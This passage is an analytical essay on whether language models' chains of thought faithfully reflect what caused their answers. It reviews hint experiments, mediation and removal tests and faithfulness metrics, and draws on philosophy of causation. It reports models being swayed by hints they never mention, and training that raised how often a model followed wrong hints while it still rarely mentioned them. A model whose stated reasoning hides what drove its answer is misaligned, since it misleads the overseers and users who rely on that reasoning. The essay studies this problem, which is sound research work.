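averaged over questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma at k = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. For the other hints, it hardly rose in most cases.

This is weak evidence for their explanation. The measure rises with k whenever the model has any chance of mentioning the hint. If each response has an independent 10% chance of mentioning it, the probability of at least one mention in 16 responses is 81%. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random mentions would make the measure rise similarly for every kind of hint, but that is true only if each kind is about equally likely to be mentioned. With a 0.1% chance per response, the probability after 16 responses is under 2%. The results therefore fit a model that sometimes mentions the hint, at a rate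 that depends on the hint. A mention in one response also doesn't make the reasoning in another a better report of what shaped its answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues found that chains of thought that omitted hints tended to be longer than those that acknowledged them, which makes lack of space a weaker explanation for the omissions.

Sometimes a model learns to leave the hint out of its stated reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes training on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model follow wrong hints much more often, while its rate of mentioning hints stayed low. Four modified training methods made it mention hints substantially more often.

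*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers the simpler explanation that mentioning a hint rarely helps a model answer. Writing down a partial result or useful fact makes it available for later steps, but a short hint is already in the prompt. On this view, the model has no particular reason to mention or conceal the hint.

### Influence through a chain that never mentions the hint

The kind of mediation analysis described earlier provides the most direct evidence that these chains can be causes. Zaman and Srivastava took chains that the small models had written after seeing the professor hint, kept those that never mentioned the hint, and placed them after the question without the hint. The chains made the hinted answer significantly more likely for every model and every set of questions. This analysis measures the whole route from hint to answer, so it doesn't depend on the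 mistaken assumption that dependence carries over from one link to the next.

When the metadata contained the answer, most of its effect usually bypassed the chain, whereas the black squares generally had more effect through the chain. Qwen3-32B was an exception, because the chains it produced when given the metadata made the hinted answer less likely.

A hint can change a model's stated reasoning without being mentioned in it. In one example, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be free of obstructions, which supported the hinted option. In others, it introduced false statements or skipped options it had considered when it wasn't given the hint.

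An indirect effect doesn't establish that the argument influenced the answer. If a chain of reasoning ends by stating the hinted answer, the model may just copy that answer, as Garcia found small models often do.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* partly addresses this problem by using only the beginnings of chains. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model questions along with a wrong answer suggested by a professor, and selected chains that reached that answer without mentioning the professor. They copied the first few sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue 100 times from each starting point. The model generally reached the wrong answer more often when they copied more sentences. Across 30 questions, the hint's influence built up gradually, which would be unlikely if only a final statement of the answer mattered.

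So a hidden influence can affect the answer by helping to produce sentences in the chain that the answer depends on. It is unclear how common this is, because the researchers selected chains that had already led to the hinted answer.

### The case for calling omissions unfaithful

Barez and colleagues can accept all this, because their standard of faithfulness requires completeness as well as an effect on the answer. In their view, a chain of thought that affects the answer but omits another influence is better than one with no effect, but it can still mislead. In a medical case, for example, the chain might justify a recommendation convincingly but omit the model's reliance on a spurious correlation, and a doctor who checked every stated step would miss the problem.

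They also do not require a complete record of the computation. A chain may omit much of what happened inside the network and still be informative enough for the task. This weakens the argument from brevity, because a few words about the professor would be enough to tell a reader why the model changed its answer, without a description of every attention head.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) likewise treats incompleteness as a type of unfaithfulness. One of its measures compares how much each concept in a question affects the answer with how often the explanation credits that concept. This is more informative than a yes-or-no judgment, since an explanation can credit a minor influence and omit a major one.

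Readers may not be able to make up for the omission by checking the argument. In informal tests for *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, the researchers showed other models chains of thought that had been influenced by hints. Even leading models that could easily answer the question on their own often accepted the flawed reasoning.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* is more optimistic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, with clues to the answers. Some clues were trivial, while others needed calculation. METR called a chain of thought strictly faithful if it acknowledged the clue, and faithful in a relaxed sense if it acknowledged the clue or showed the main steps of working it out. When the clues were too complex to use without written reasoning, only three of 21,272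 chains plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

A separate model, given the problem and the response but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases in which a clue had been used and correctly identified 96.2% of the cases without one. It did almost as well with trivial clues, which the chains often didn't mention. An incomplete chain can therefore still give an attentive reader strong evidence of an influence it leaves out.

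These results may not carry over to less artificial cases. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues. The problems were also beyond the models' ability, which probably made a borrowed answer easier to spot. In the multiple-choice hint tests, the model can often argue plausibly for the wrong option. A bias that affects many small judgements may be harder still to detect, because the model never has to work it out in writing.

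### Why this answer rather than that one

Some philosophers hold that a causal claim is incomplete unless it includes an alternative to the cause and an alternative to the effect. "Ann took the train to Leeds because her car was at the garage" explains why she took the train rather than the car, but not why she went to Leeds rather than York. On this contrastive view, the full form of a causal claim is "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*".

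Suppose a model would answer A without a hint, but answers D with one, and its chain doesn't mention the hint. Two claims can both be true:

- The hint, rather than no hint, caused the model to answer D rather than A.
- The chain written under the hint, rather than the chain it would have written otherwise, caused the model to answer D rather than A, with the hint in the prompt either way.

In the earlier mediation table, the first contrast is the total effect, 0.70. The second is the 0.45 difference that the hinted chain makes when the question already contains the hint. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a chain can make this second kind of difference without mentioning the hint. But a reader who sees only that chain will not learn about the total effect, as Barez and colleagues point out.

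In a hiring example, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports that a candidate's ethnicity and gender affected how often a model wrote that the candidate was "too senior for a mid-level role", and that such statements affected its evaluation. If the model rejects a candidate after writing this, the remark about seniority may well explain why it rejected the candidate rather than accepting them. But neither the remark nor the rest of the chain explains why the model would have treated an otherwise identical candidate of another ethnicity differently, which is what a court examining discrimination would want to know.

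It also matters which answers are compared. Zaman and Srivastava found that chains which never mentioned the hint often raised the probability of the hinted answer and lowered the combined probability of the other options. But the combined figure doesn't show which option became less likely. A chain might rule out A, the original answer, without favouring D, the hinted answer, over B. To explain the switch from A to D, a researcher could instead measure how the chain changes log[p(D) / p(A)]. Making the same comparison between D and B would show whether the chain favoured D in particular.

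## Whether the reasoning worked through its meaning

A chain of thought can change a model's answer even when the reasons stated in it play no part. The extra computation that comes with writing more text may be enough to change the answer, or the model may respond to an incidental feature of the text, such as how often it mentions one option. In both cases the chain caused the answer, but a reader who took the stated reason to be the model's reason would be wrong.

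### Reasons as causes

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reasons for which people act are causes of their actions. Someone can have a good reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Davidson thought the reason they acted on is the one that caused the action.

By 1973 Davidson had recognized that a reason can cause an action without the person acting for that reason. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish and belief are a reason to let go, and they cause him to let go, but he does not let go for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, meaning that the reason caused the action in the wrong way.

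A model's stated reasoning could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a chain of thought contains a good argument for option B, but the model picks B because the letter appears six times. The argument supports the answer, and the text containing it caused the answer. But the model would also have picked B after an argument against B that used the letter just as often.

### The soprano and the glass

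The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes Fred Dretske's example of a soprano who shatters a glass with a high note. What she sings may have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the sound's acoustic properties, not its meaning.

If meaning could never matter in a language model because the network computes only with numbers, the same kind of argument would show that it never matters in people. Dretske raised this worry about people. A vending machine responds to a coin's physical make-up, so a good enough counterfeit works as well as a real quarter, even though only the real one came from the mint. If thoughts get their meaning from their relations to the outside world, the brain likewise seems to respond only to their physical properties and not to what they mean.

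Dretske answers by distinguishing what triggers an effect from what explains why the trigger has that effect. The physical form of a belief triggers a movement, but the brain learned to connect the two because of what the belief indicates. Similarly, training may have led a model to connect statements about low income with loan rejections because of what those statements are about. Critics object that this explains the learning but not what happens now. The objection is serious for claims about a single run, because a sentence could have gained its influence through its meaning and still work through repetition in that run.

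Davidson later rejected the question of whether an event causes its effect because of its mental or its physical properties. On his view, the event simply causes the effect, and asking which properties were responsible is like asking whether the effect came from describing the event in English or in German. This seems to dismiss the question too quickly. The soprano would still have broken the glass if she had sung nonsense at the same pitch and volume, so it is an ordinary fact that the breaking did not depend on what her words meant.

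Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer proposed that a property of a cause matters, roughly, if the effect would have been different had the cause lacked it. But removing one property usually removes others. Nobody can change what a chain of thought means while keeping every word and its context the same, so a changed answer might be due to the words. Researchers therefore have to compare several texts.

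### Causes in proportion to their effects

Stephen Yablo's idea of proportionality (1992) helps to decide which texts to compare. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. The proportionate cause is that the triangle is red. "It was scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too, and "it was coloured" is too general, because the pigeon would have ignored blue. Woodward applies the idea to choosing variables, which should capture the differences that matter to the effect and leave out the rest.

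For a chain c with meaning m(c), and another chain c′, meaning is in proportion to the answer A on question q to the extent that:

- P(A | q, c) = P(A | q, c′) whenever m(c) = m(c′);
- P(A | q, c) ≠ P(A | q, c′) when m(c) and m(c′) differ in a way that bears on the answer.

If a paraphrase leaves the answer unchanged, the exact wording is too specific to be the proportionate cause. Length is too general if replacing the reasoning with dots of the same length changes the answer. There are levels in between. When a small model copies the last line of a chain, as in Garcia's experiments, the proportionate cause is the stated total rather than the argument for it.

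### Basing a belief on a reason

Epistemologists have a parallel debate about what it takes to base a belief on a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example from Alvin Plantinga. Someone sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills hot tea and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Their belief that they see Sylvia helped cause the belief about their leg, but is no evidence for it.

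McCain (2012) tries to exclude such cases with an interventionist account. It requires a person's reasons to be direct and actual causes of the belief, and together to be enough to sustain it without its other direct causes. Seeing Sylvia affects the belief about the leg only through the spill, so it doesn't count as one of the reasons. But the account also implies that the early steps of a long argument are not part of the basis for its conclusion, because they act through later steps. The account also wouldn't exclude the repeated letter B if the variable is the text, since the text affects the answer directly.

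Other accounts put conditions on how the reason causes the belief. Ru Ye requires that the reason cause the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. John Turri requires that the causal process manifest one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". According to Blake-Turner, defenders of causal theories of belief and of action have begun to rely on dispositions like these. Turri's condition suits language models better than Ye's, because researchers can test for a habit without first settling whether a model has beliefs. If a model follows an argument because of its form, it should also follow arguments of the same form about other subjects. The patching experiments with made-up names, in which each patch implied one particular answer, come close to such a test.

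Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a simpler dispositional account, in which a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief after losing the reason.

Some philosophers deny that the reason has to cause the belief. In Keith Lehrer's example, a superstitious lawyer believes that a client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. The lawyer then works out a complicated proof of the client's innocence and recognises that it is sound, but only faith in the cards is strong enough to sustain the belief. Lehrer thinks the proof can still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagrees because the cards alone produced the belief. Goldman's view is more useful for checking an automated decision, because a sound argument that did nothing to produce the decision is a poor guide to what the system will decide next time.

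People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In a study published in 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, so their explanations may be no better than an observer's guess.

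### A chain that passes one test and fails another

An invented example shows how a chain can matter without its stated reason mattering. A model assesses a loan application and writes that the applicant earns £24,000, which is below the £30,000 the loan requires. It then rejects the application. A researcher reruns the decision many times under four conditions:

| What the model has before it answers | Rejections |
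|---|---|
| The application and the model's own chain | 90% |
| The application and no chain | 30% |
| The application and a row of dots as long as the chain | 86% |
| The application with the income raised to £45,000, and a new chain | 89% |

The chain passes the removal test, because deleting it lowers the rejection rate by 60 percentage points. But replacing it with dots restores 56 of those points, so the effect seems to depend on the chain's length rather than its words. Raising the income also barely changes the rejection rate. The new chains give another reason for rejection, such as a short time in the current job.

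In a single run where the model rejected the applicant but would have approved them without the chain, all four theories count the chain as a cause of the rejection. The chain passes the but-for test, intervening on it changes the answer, and it is an actual cause with no need for a witness. A mechanist who traced the computation would find that it ran through the activations at the chain's tokens.

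None of these verdicts settles whether the stated income was the reason, because each theory starts from variables that someone has already chosen. The chain is a cause if the variable is whether a chain is present, but the evidence is mostly against this if the variable is what the chain states about income, with the length held fixed. Switching theories does not help in choosing the variable, but proportionality does, because the first two comparisons in the table show that dots work nearly as well as a chain, which "whether a chain is present" leaves out.

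The model in this example might also have a backup, using the stated income when it is present and other information when dots replace it. A meaning test can therefore miss a cause that a backup hides, just as a removal test can.

### Filler and paraphrase

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that models did no better with dots in place of the reasoning than with no reasoning at all, which is evidence against length as the cause. They also found that rewording the start of the reasoning hardly changed accuracy on most tasks, which is evidence against exact wording as the cause.

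In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that the result about dots does not always hold. They trained small transformers that could solve two artificial problems with the help of dots but not by answering immediately. These models needed special training to use the dots, but some large models now benefit from filler without such training, as in the earlier case of Gemini 3 Pro and counting tokens. Researchers can therefore no longer assume that a longer text helps only through its content.

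Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, reran these tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with LogiQA, a set of logic questions. They measured how much each edit changed the model's score for its answer, on a scale from −1 to 1:

- cutting the chain short: 0.65
- replacing it with filler: 0.65
- adding a mistake: 0.40
- paraphrasing it: −0.04

Filler had almost exactly the same effect as cutting the chain short, so the extra length doesn't seem to have helped this model. Paraphrasing the chain had almost no effect, as we would expect if the answer depended on the chain's meaning. But a paraphrase also preserves names, numbers and any answer already stated in the chain. The results therefore fit both a model that picks out a few key items and one that follows the argument.

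Written reasoning can also help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) cite experiments in which models trained on invalid or nonsensical reasoning performed even better than others. They take this as a reason to doubt that written reasoning is always evidence of real reasoning. But those models learned from text whose apparent meaning was no guide to the answer, and a model trained on ordinary arguments may well have learned to use their meaning.

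### Removing shared concepts

The main experiment by Wang and colleagues looks for meaning inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of content, so researchers often treat it as a concept. For each question, they:

1. had the model answer without a chain, and recorded which features were active at the answer;
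2. had it answer after its own chain, and recorded them again;
3. found the features that were active both times;
4. subtracted those shared features from the run without a chain, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

The last measure is

- Δp = P(answer | original activations) − P(answer | activations without the shared features)

Averaged over layers, the falls were:

| Model | LogiQA | OpenbookQA (science) | ARC-Easy (science) | GSM8K (word problems) |
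|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.12 |

The controls were fairly good. For Qwen3 8B on LogiQA, subtracting features that were not shared lowered the probability by only 0.14 to 0.17. The effect on multiple-choice questions was almost unchanged when Wang and colleagues did not subtract the features that encode the answer letters. Features that were shared on more than 90% of questions might reflect only the multiple-choice format. Without those features, an average of 87% of the effect remained, but only 30% remained for Llama on LogiQA.

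Wang and colleagues interpret a large fall as a sign that the chain is faithful, but their design doesn't support this. As in the unlearning test, they used only questions whose answers didn't depend on having a chain, and their main measurement comes from a run without one. Removing the shared features from the run with a chain had a similarly large effect. This shows that the model uses much the same features to answer with or without a chain, but the question alone could have activated them.

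The pattern across tasks supports the same conclusion. The falls are largest on easy science questions, where Lanham and colleagues found that removing the chain rarely changed the answer. They are smallest on word problems, where several studies have found that chains matter a great deal. This may be partly because the probability can't fall by more than its starting value, and a model is often unsure of the answer to a word problem before it has done any working.

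Shared features can also be implausible as reasons for the answer. For a question about the decline of Chinese folk art, the shared features included one for Chinese proper nouns and one for examination-style text. The answer was that folk culture needs protecting, and neither feature is a reason to think so. Wang and colleagues note that some concepts with a large effect never appear in the chain.

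### Changing what the model called decisive

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more direct test, which changes whatever in the prompt the chain presents as decisive and checks whether the model's new answer fits its original reasoning. Raising the income in the loan example is such a test. The test closely matches the dispositional account of basing, because it checks whether the model changes its answer when the stated reason no longer holds. It also reverses the hint test, because the model rather than the researcher names the influence.

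The proposal comes without results, and it has a limitation. Changing the loan application affects everything the model does with it, including what it writes. If raising the income had turned the rejection into an approval, we would know that income mattered to the decision, but not whether the written sentence about income did. The model could have used the figure directly and written the sentence only as a report of that.

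Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested a broader version of the idea. One model answers a question, and a second model, the simulator, tries to predict how the first will answer a related question. The related question sometimes reverses the original or mentions different things. The simulator sees either the first model's chain of thought and answer or the answer alone, and the difference between its scores in the two cases measures how much the chain helps it predict. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison between people's explanations and an observer's guess.

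Before any special training, the chains of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B added only 1.5 percentage points to the simulator's accuracy on each of two question sets, one about what follows from a sentence and one about justice. Hase and Potts had chosen related questions on which the two models disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator had good reason to use the chain. The stated reasons were evidently of little help in predicting how the model would answer those questions.

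They then trained the model on chains that led to correct predictions. The chain's contribution rose to 2.4 points on the first set and 3.0 on the second. On two other sets, the simulator improved mainly because the model's answers became easier to predict, with or without the chain.

Training worked much better with hints. On the first set, the simulator detected 87% of hint-driven answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In one case, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. The trained model wrote that eating it was inconsiderate, but that it would adjust its answer to the user's view. In a test with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, however, training hardly helped with hints that argued against an option, and Hase and Potts saw no transfer between hints and the broader kind of question. The models may have learned to report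 one type of influence without getting better at reporting their reasons in general.

A chain can also pass this prediction test without having caused anything, because an accurate description of a finished computation would help the simulator just as much. To show that the stated reason affected the answer through the chain, a researcher would need to run the prediction test and also edit the reason itself, in a way that keeps the model from simply reacting to an inconsistency.

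### Whether the standard is too high

A defender of the simpler tests can object that these requirements are too strict for a language model. Paul Boghossian holds that a person infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it. On that view, as Millière and Buckner point out, a model without beliefs cannot reason at all, and no experiment on its text would change that.

Many philosophers think the requirement is too strict even for people. Young children seem to base beliefs on reasons before they have any concept of evidence. People may also be unaware of their reasons. Keith Korcz's *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* gives the example of customers who come to believe that a bar sells hot pretzels because of subliminal messages they never notice. Millière and Buckner describe less demanding accounts. In one, the important distinction is between a learned link between particular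 contents, such as "curiosity killed the" and "cat", and a procedure that works the same way whatever the content. They cite a transformer that learned such a procedure for tracking variables in simple programs. In another case, a language model had a general mechanism for syllogisms, but its knowledge of the world could override that mechanism.

The objection succeeds against the demand for reasons in the full human sense. A bank's auditor needs to know whether a different income would have changed the decision, and whether the decision would have been the same with dots in place of the sentence about income. The auditor can ask both questions without assuming that the model has beliefs or understands why a low income counts against a loan. A test that only removes the chain of thought can't answer either question.

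## Which theory each test assumes and where the verdicts conflict

Researchers rarely name a theory of causation when they test a chain of thought, but their choice of what to change and what to hold fixed commits them to one. The table below matches eight families of test to the theories. Here, a false positive means finding an effect that the chain's reasoning did not have, and a false negative means missing an effect that it did have.

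| Test | What the researcher changes | What stays fixed | Theory | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Whether there is a chain, or how much of it | The question | Counterfactual (but-for) | Losing the extra computation changes the answer, though the words did not matter | A backup gives the same answer |
| Editing | The text of a step | The question and the text before the edit, sometimes also the text after it | Interventionist (total effect) | The edit disturbs the model, or the model copies a planted answer | The model notices the error and repairs it |
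| Resampling | One sentence, which the model writes again | The question and the text before the sentence | Counterfactual (closest worlds) | Keeping only runs where an idea never returns selects runs that differ in other ways | The model writes the same idea again |
| Mediation | The question and the chain, separately | The chain while the question changes, and the reverse | Interventionist (direct and indirect effects) | The chain ends with the answer, and the model copies it | The hint and the chain work only together, so the indirect effect is zero |
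| Patching | Activations at one token and layer | The rest of the run up to that place | Mechanistic | The patch creates an unnatural state that opens an unused route | The information has already moved elsewhere |
| Hint | A hint in the prompt | The rest of the prompt | Counterfactual for the hint, none for the chain | The chain mentions the hint but has no effect on the answer | The chain carries the hint's influence without mentioning it |
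| Paraphrase | The wording of the chain | Its meaning | Interventionist, with proportionality | The answer stays the same because the model ignores the chain | The new wording disturbs a model that does use the meaning |
| Decision-rule | The fact that the chain calls decisive | The rest of the prompt | Interventionist, with the dispositional account of basing | The model uses the fact directly, and the chain only reports it | Another reason takes over when the first one goes |

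The match between tests and theories is inexact in places. Patching is also an intervention, so an interventionist can accept its results without requiring an account of the whole mechanism. None of the eight tests assumes the actual-causation view. Kang and colleagues came closest when they froze a model's attention, but they took the attention patterns from other runs.

In a removal test, a changed answer is evidence that the chain caused the answer, but in a paraphrase test it is evidence against this. A model that ignores its chain therefore fails the removal test and passes the paraphrase test, so a good paraphrase score is weak evidence of causation without separate evidence that the chain can change the answer.

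The tests were also designed to find different faults. Lanham and colleagues cut chains short and planted mistakes in them to detect reasoning that a model writes after its answer is already certain. They considered separately the possibility that a chain improves answers by giving the model extra computation. A chain can have either fault without the other, so two of these tests can disagree without either being wrong.

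*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* uses a test similar to the decision-rule test, which also needs no planted hint. Models answer pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. The paper classed 16.3% of pairs as unfaithful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1. If a model's reasoning supports "yes" both times, the model may have a bias toward "yes" that appears in neither chain of thought, though a single contradictory pair could also be an ordinary mistake.

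### Six cases under four theories

In the next table, each cell answers the question of whether the chain caused the answer.

| Case | Counterfactual | Interventionist | Mechanistic | Actual causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chain supplies the answer while a backup stands idle | No on the but-for test, usually yes on Lewis's fuller theories | Yes, as a direct cause | Yes | Yes |
| The chain and another route both operate, and either would be enough | No | Yes, with the other route switched off | Yes, and so did the other route | Yes, alone or jointly, depending on the definition |
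| The model settles its answer first and never uses the chain | No | No, unless a different chain would change the answer | No | No |
| A hint works through a chain that never mentions it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The chain's length helps but its content does not | Yes for its presence, no for its content | The same | The same | The same |
| The chain only selects the route to the answer | No on the but-for test, yes on Lewis's series of dependences | Not a total cause, but a contributing one | Yes for the route taken, no for the content of the answer | Yes for Halpern and Pearl, no for Lee and Bareinboim |

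The theories conflict when a model has a backup route that it didn't use but that could have produced the same answer. Under the but-for test, the stated reasoning is not a cause, because without it the backup would have produced the answer anyway. Interventionists and theorists of actual causation can hold the backup's route fixed and test whether the answer still depends on the reasoning. Mechanists look only at the route the model used.

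When two routes both operate and each is sufficient for the answer, neither is a cause by the but-for test, because removing one leaves the other. Under the other theories, the chain did help produce the answer, but some count it as a cause in its own right and others as half of a joint cause.

On all four theories, a chain of reasoning did not cause the answer if no change to the chain would have changed the answer. An interventionist counts the chain as a cause if the model would have followed a different chain to a different answer, as Cox and colleagues' models often did when given a chain that supported the opposite answer. A mechanist would still want to know whether the original chain helped produce the answer, because this result only shows that a chain can affect it.

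The theories agree about the case where a model doesn't mention the hint. The stated reasoning fails only the hint test, which scores whether the model discloses the hint. Zaman and Srivastava therefore treat the test as a useful measure of what a model reports, separate from faithfulness.

The theories also do not disagree about the length of the chain of thought. Two researchers who share a theory will still reach opposite verdicts if one asks whether the chain's presence caused the answer and the other asks whether its content did.

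When a chain of thought only selects the route to an answer, definitions within the same theory give different verdicts on whether it caused the answer. The answer would have been the same by either route, but each stage of the route taken depended on the stage before, and the definitions differ over which of these facts is decisive.

The theories give different verdicts mainly when the model has a second way of reaching the same answer. This is probably rarer on hard problems, which a model often can't solve without writing out its reasoning, so the choice of theory should matter less for them.

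### Two measures that split on half the items

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures of faithfulness on explanations from four models across six datasets. The models wrote these explanations after answering, so they are not chains of thought. When a model had answered wrongly, the researchers had it explain the correct answer instead, so it is less clear what reasoning the explanation could be faithful to.

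One measure averages three scores:

- whether the explanation can answer questions drawn from it;
- whether the model's answer changes when someone rewrites the explanation to support another answer;
- whether the model recognises that it lacks information once the keywords are gone.

An explanation passed if its average reached the 75th percentile for that model and dataset. The other measure used the smallest edit that would support a different answer, and an explanation passed if the model switched to that answer.

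The two measures disagreed on 50.4% of explanations on average, and on between 36% and 67% for particular models and datasets. Random mistakes are unlikely to explain this. If each measure mislabels a share e of the items, independently of the other, they disagree on a share

- 2e(1 − e)

An error rate of 10% gives 18% disagreement, and 20% gives 32%. Reaching 50% would require measures that are no better than guessing.

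Different thresholds are a better explanation for part of the gap. Suppose two measures rank every explanation in the same order, but the first passes the top three-quarters and the second passes only the top quarter. They will disagree on half the explanations, and all of those will pass only the first measure. This nearly happened on school mathematics, where an average of 119 out of 129 disputed explanations passed only the first measure. But different thresholds on a shared ranking could not produce the results for GPT-4o-mini on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where 42 disputed explanations passed only the first measure and 39 passed only the second.

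The first measure's threshold also seems not to have worked as intended. It was meant to select about a quarter of explanations, but for Mistral 7B on school mathematics, 158 of 250 passed the first measure and failed the second. At least 63% therefore passed the first measure, so many scores must have tied at the cut-off.

Differences in theory explain little of the disagreement between these two measures, because the second is almost the same as one of the three parts of the first. Dhaini and colleagues recommend treating such disagreement as measurement uncertainty, which seems right for this pair.

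### Measures against an outside standard

Disagreement between measures doesn't show which one is wrong, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created cases in which they knew a model's reason for its answer. They gave two copies of a model different false facts that led to the same answer. For example, if one copy has been given the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France and the other that London is, both answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first copy but not the second.

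They scored each measure F by how often it preferred the faithful explanation:

- D(F) = share of pairs for which F(faithful) > F(unfaithful)

Guessing on a continuous scale gives a score of 0.5. None of the seven measures beat 0.5 in all eight combinations of four tasks and two models (Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B). Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight. On multi-step reasoning, no measure did significantly better than guessing.

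Some of these failures are too large to be noise. On the fact-checking task, the test that replaces the explanation with filler scored 0.824 for Qwen but 0.280 for Gemma, far worse than guessing. One likely reason is that removal tests measure whether an explanation affects the answer, which is not what the benchmark measures. Both explanations support "no", so both may affect the answer, and there is little reason to expect a removal test to favour the one that states the model's own reason.

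Other failures come from the benchmark. In the main experiments, the researchers supplied the false facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. As a check, they measured whether the faithful explanation was less surprising to the model than the unfaithful one. On the analogy task, this was true less than half the time, so the supposedly correct verdicts there are doubtful. The scoring also counts ties as failures, which lowers the results of measures with only two possible scores. The yes-or-no version of the filler test scored 0.008 for Qwen on fact-checking, mostly because it gave both explanations the same score.

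*Faithfulness as Information Flow* used the hint test as its standard. It divides faithfulness into three properties, where Q is the question, C the chain and A the answer:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, meaning that the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: I(Q; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the question adds almost nothing once the chain is known.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C.

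A chain of reasoning can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a chain that ends by stating the answer would be sufficient for that answer, regardless of the reasoning before it.

To measure necessity, the paper blocks the answer's access to the chain and calculates how far the probabilities of the possible answers move:

- D_KL[ p(A | Q, C) ‖ p(A | Q) ]

The paper compared Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judging models, Qwen's chains acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%. Yet Qwen scored lower on the necessity measure, so the paper concludes that this measure ranked the models in the wrong order. Measures based on entropy, and on the answer's sensitivity to tiny changes in the question or chain, gave the expected order.

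That conclusion assumes that a model that discloses hints more often depends more on its chain. The hint test can't establish this, because it doesn't change the chain. Qwen may disclose hints more often and also have a better backup way of reaching its answer, in which case both results are correct. Blocking access to the chain is a removal test, and such tests miss causes that have backups. Two models are also too few to validate a measure, since an uninformative one would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

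The paper found a clearer fault in a related measure, which blocks the answer's access to the question. In a model trained to repair code, the measure's result varied strongly with the model's certainty in its answer. Choosing another theory of causation would not fix this fault in the measure.

### Training for one measure

If all the measures tracked a single property, training a model to score better on one should raise its scores on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a framework called FaithMATE. They had three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters write several chains of thought for each question and scored the chains on one measure. They then trained each model on the highest-scoring chains. In half the runs, the training also contrasted these with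 the lowest-scoring chains. Finally, they rescored each model on the other measures.

Four of the measures alter the chain by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. Training for one of them improved another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. By chance, about 36 would have improved in each set. Even the best training target raised the other scores by an average of only about 0.018 on a scale from −1 to 1.

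Training for sensitivity to planted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two measures are in tension, because one rewards a model for reacting to changes and the other for staying the same. The count alone is weak evidence, since a fair coin gives at least 8 heads in 12 tosses about 19% of the time. But another of their experiments also supports this explanation. When they merged a Llama model trained on shortened chains with one trained on filler, its score for shortened chains rose from 0.12 to 0.38, while its paraphrase score moved from −0.02 to −0.04, further from the ideal of zero.

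The two aims are compatible in theory, and proportionality requires both. But a model trained only to react to changes can succeed by reacting to every change, including changes of wording.

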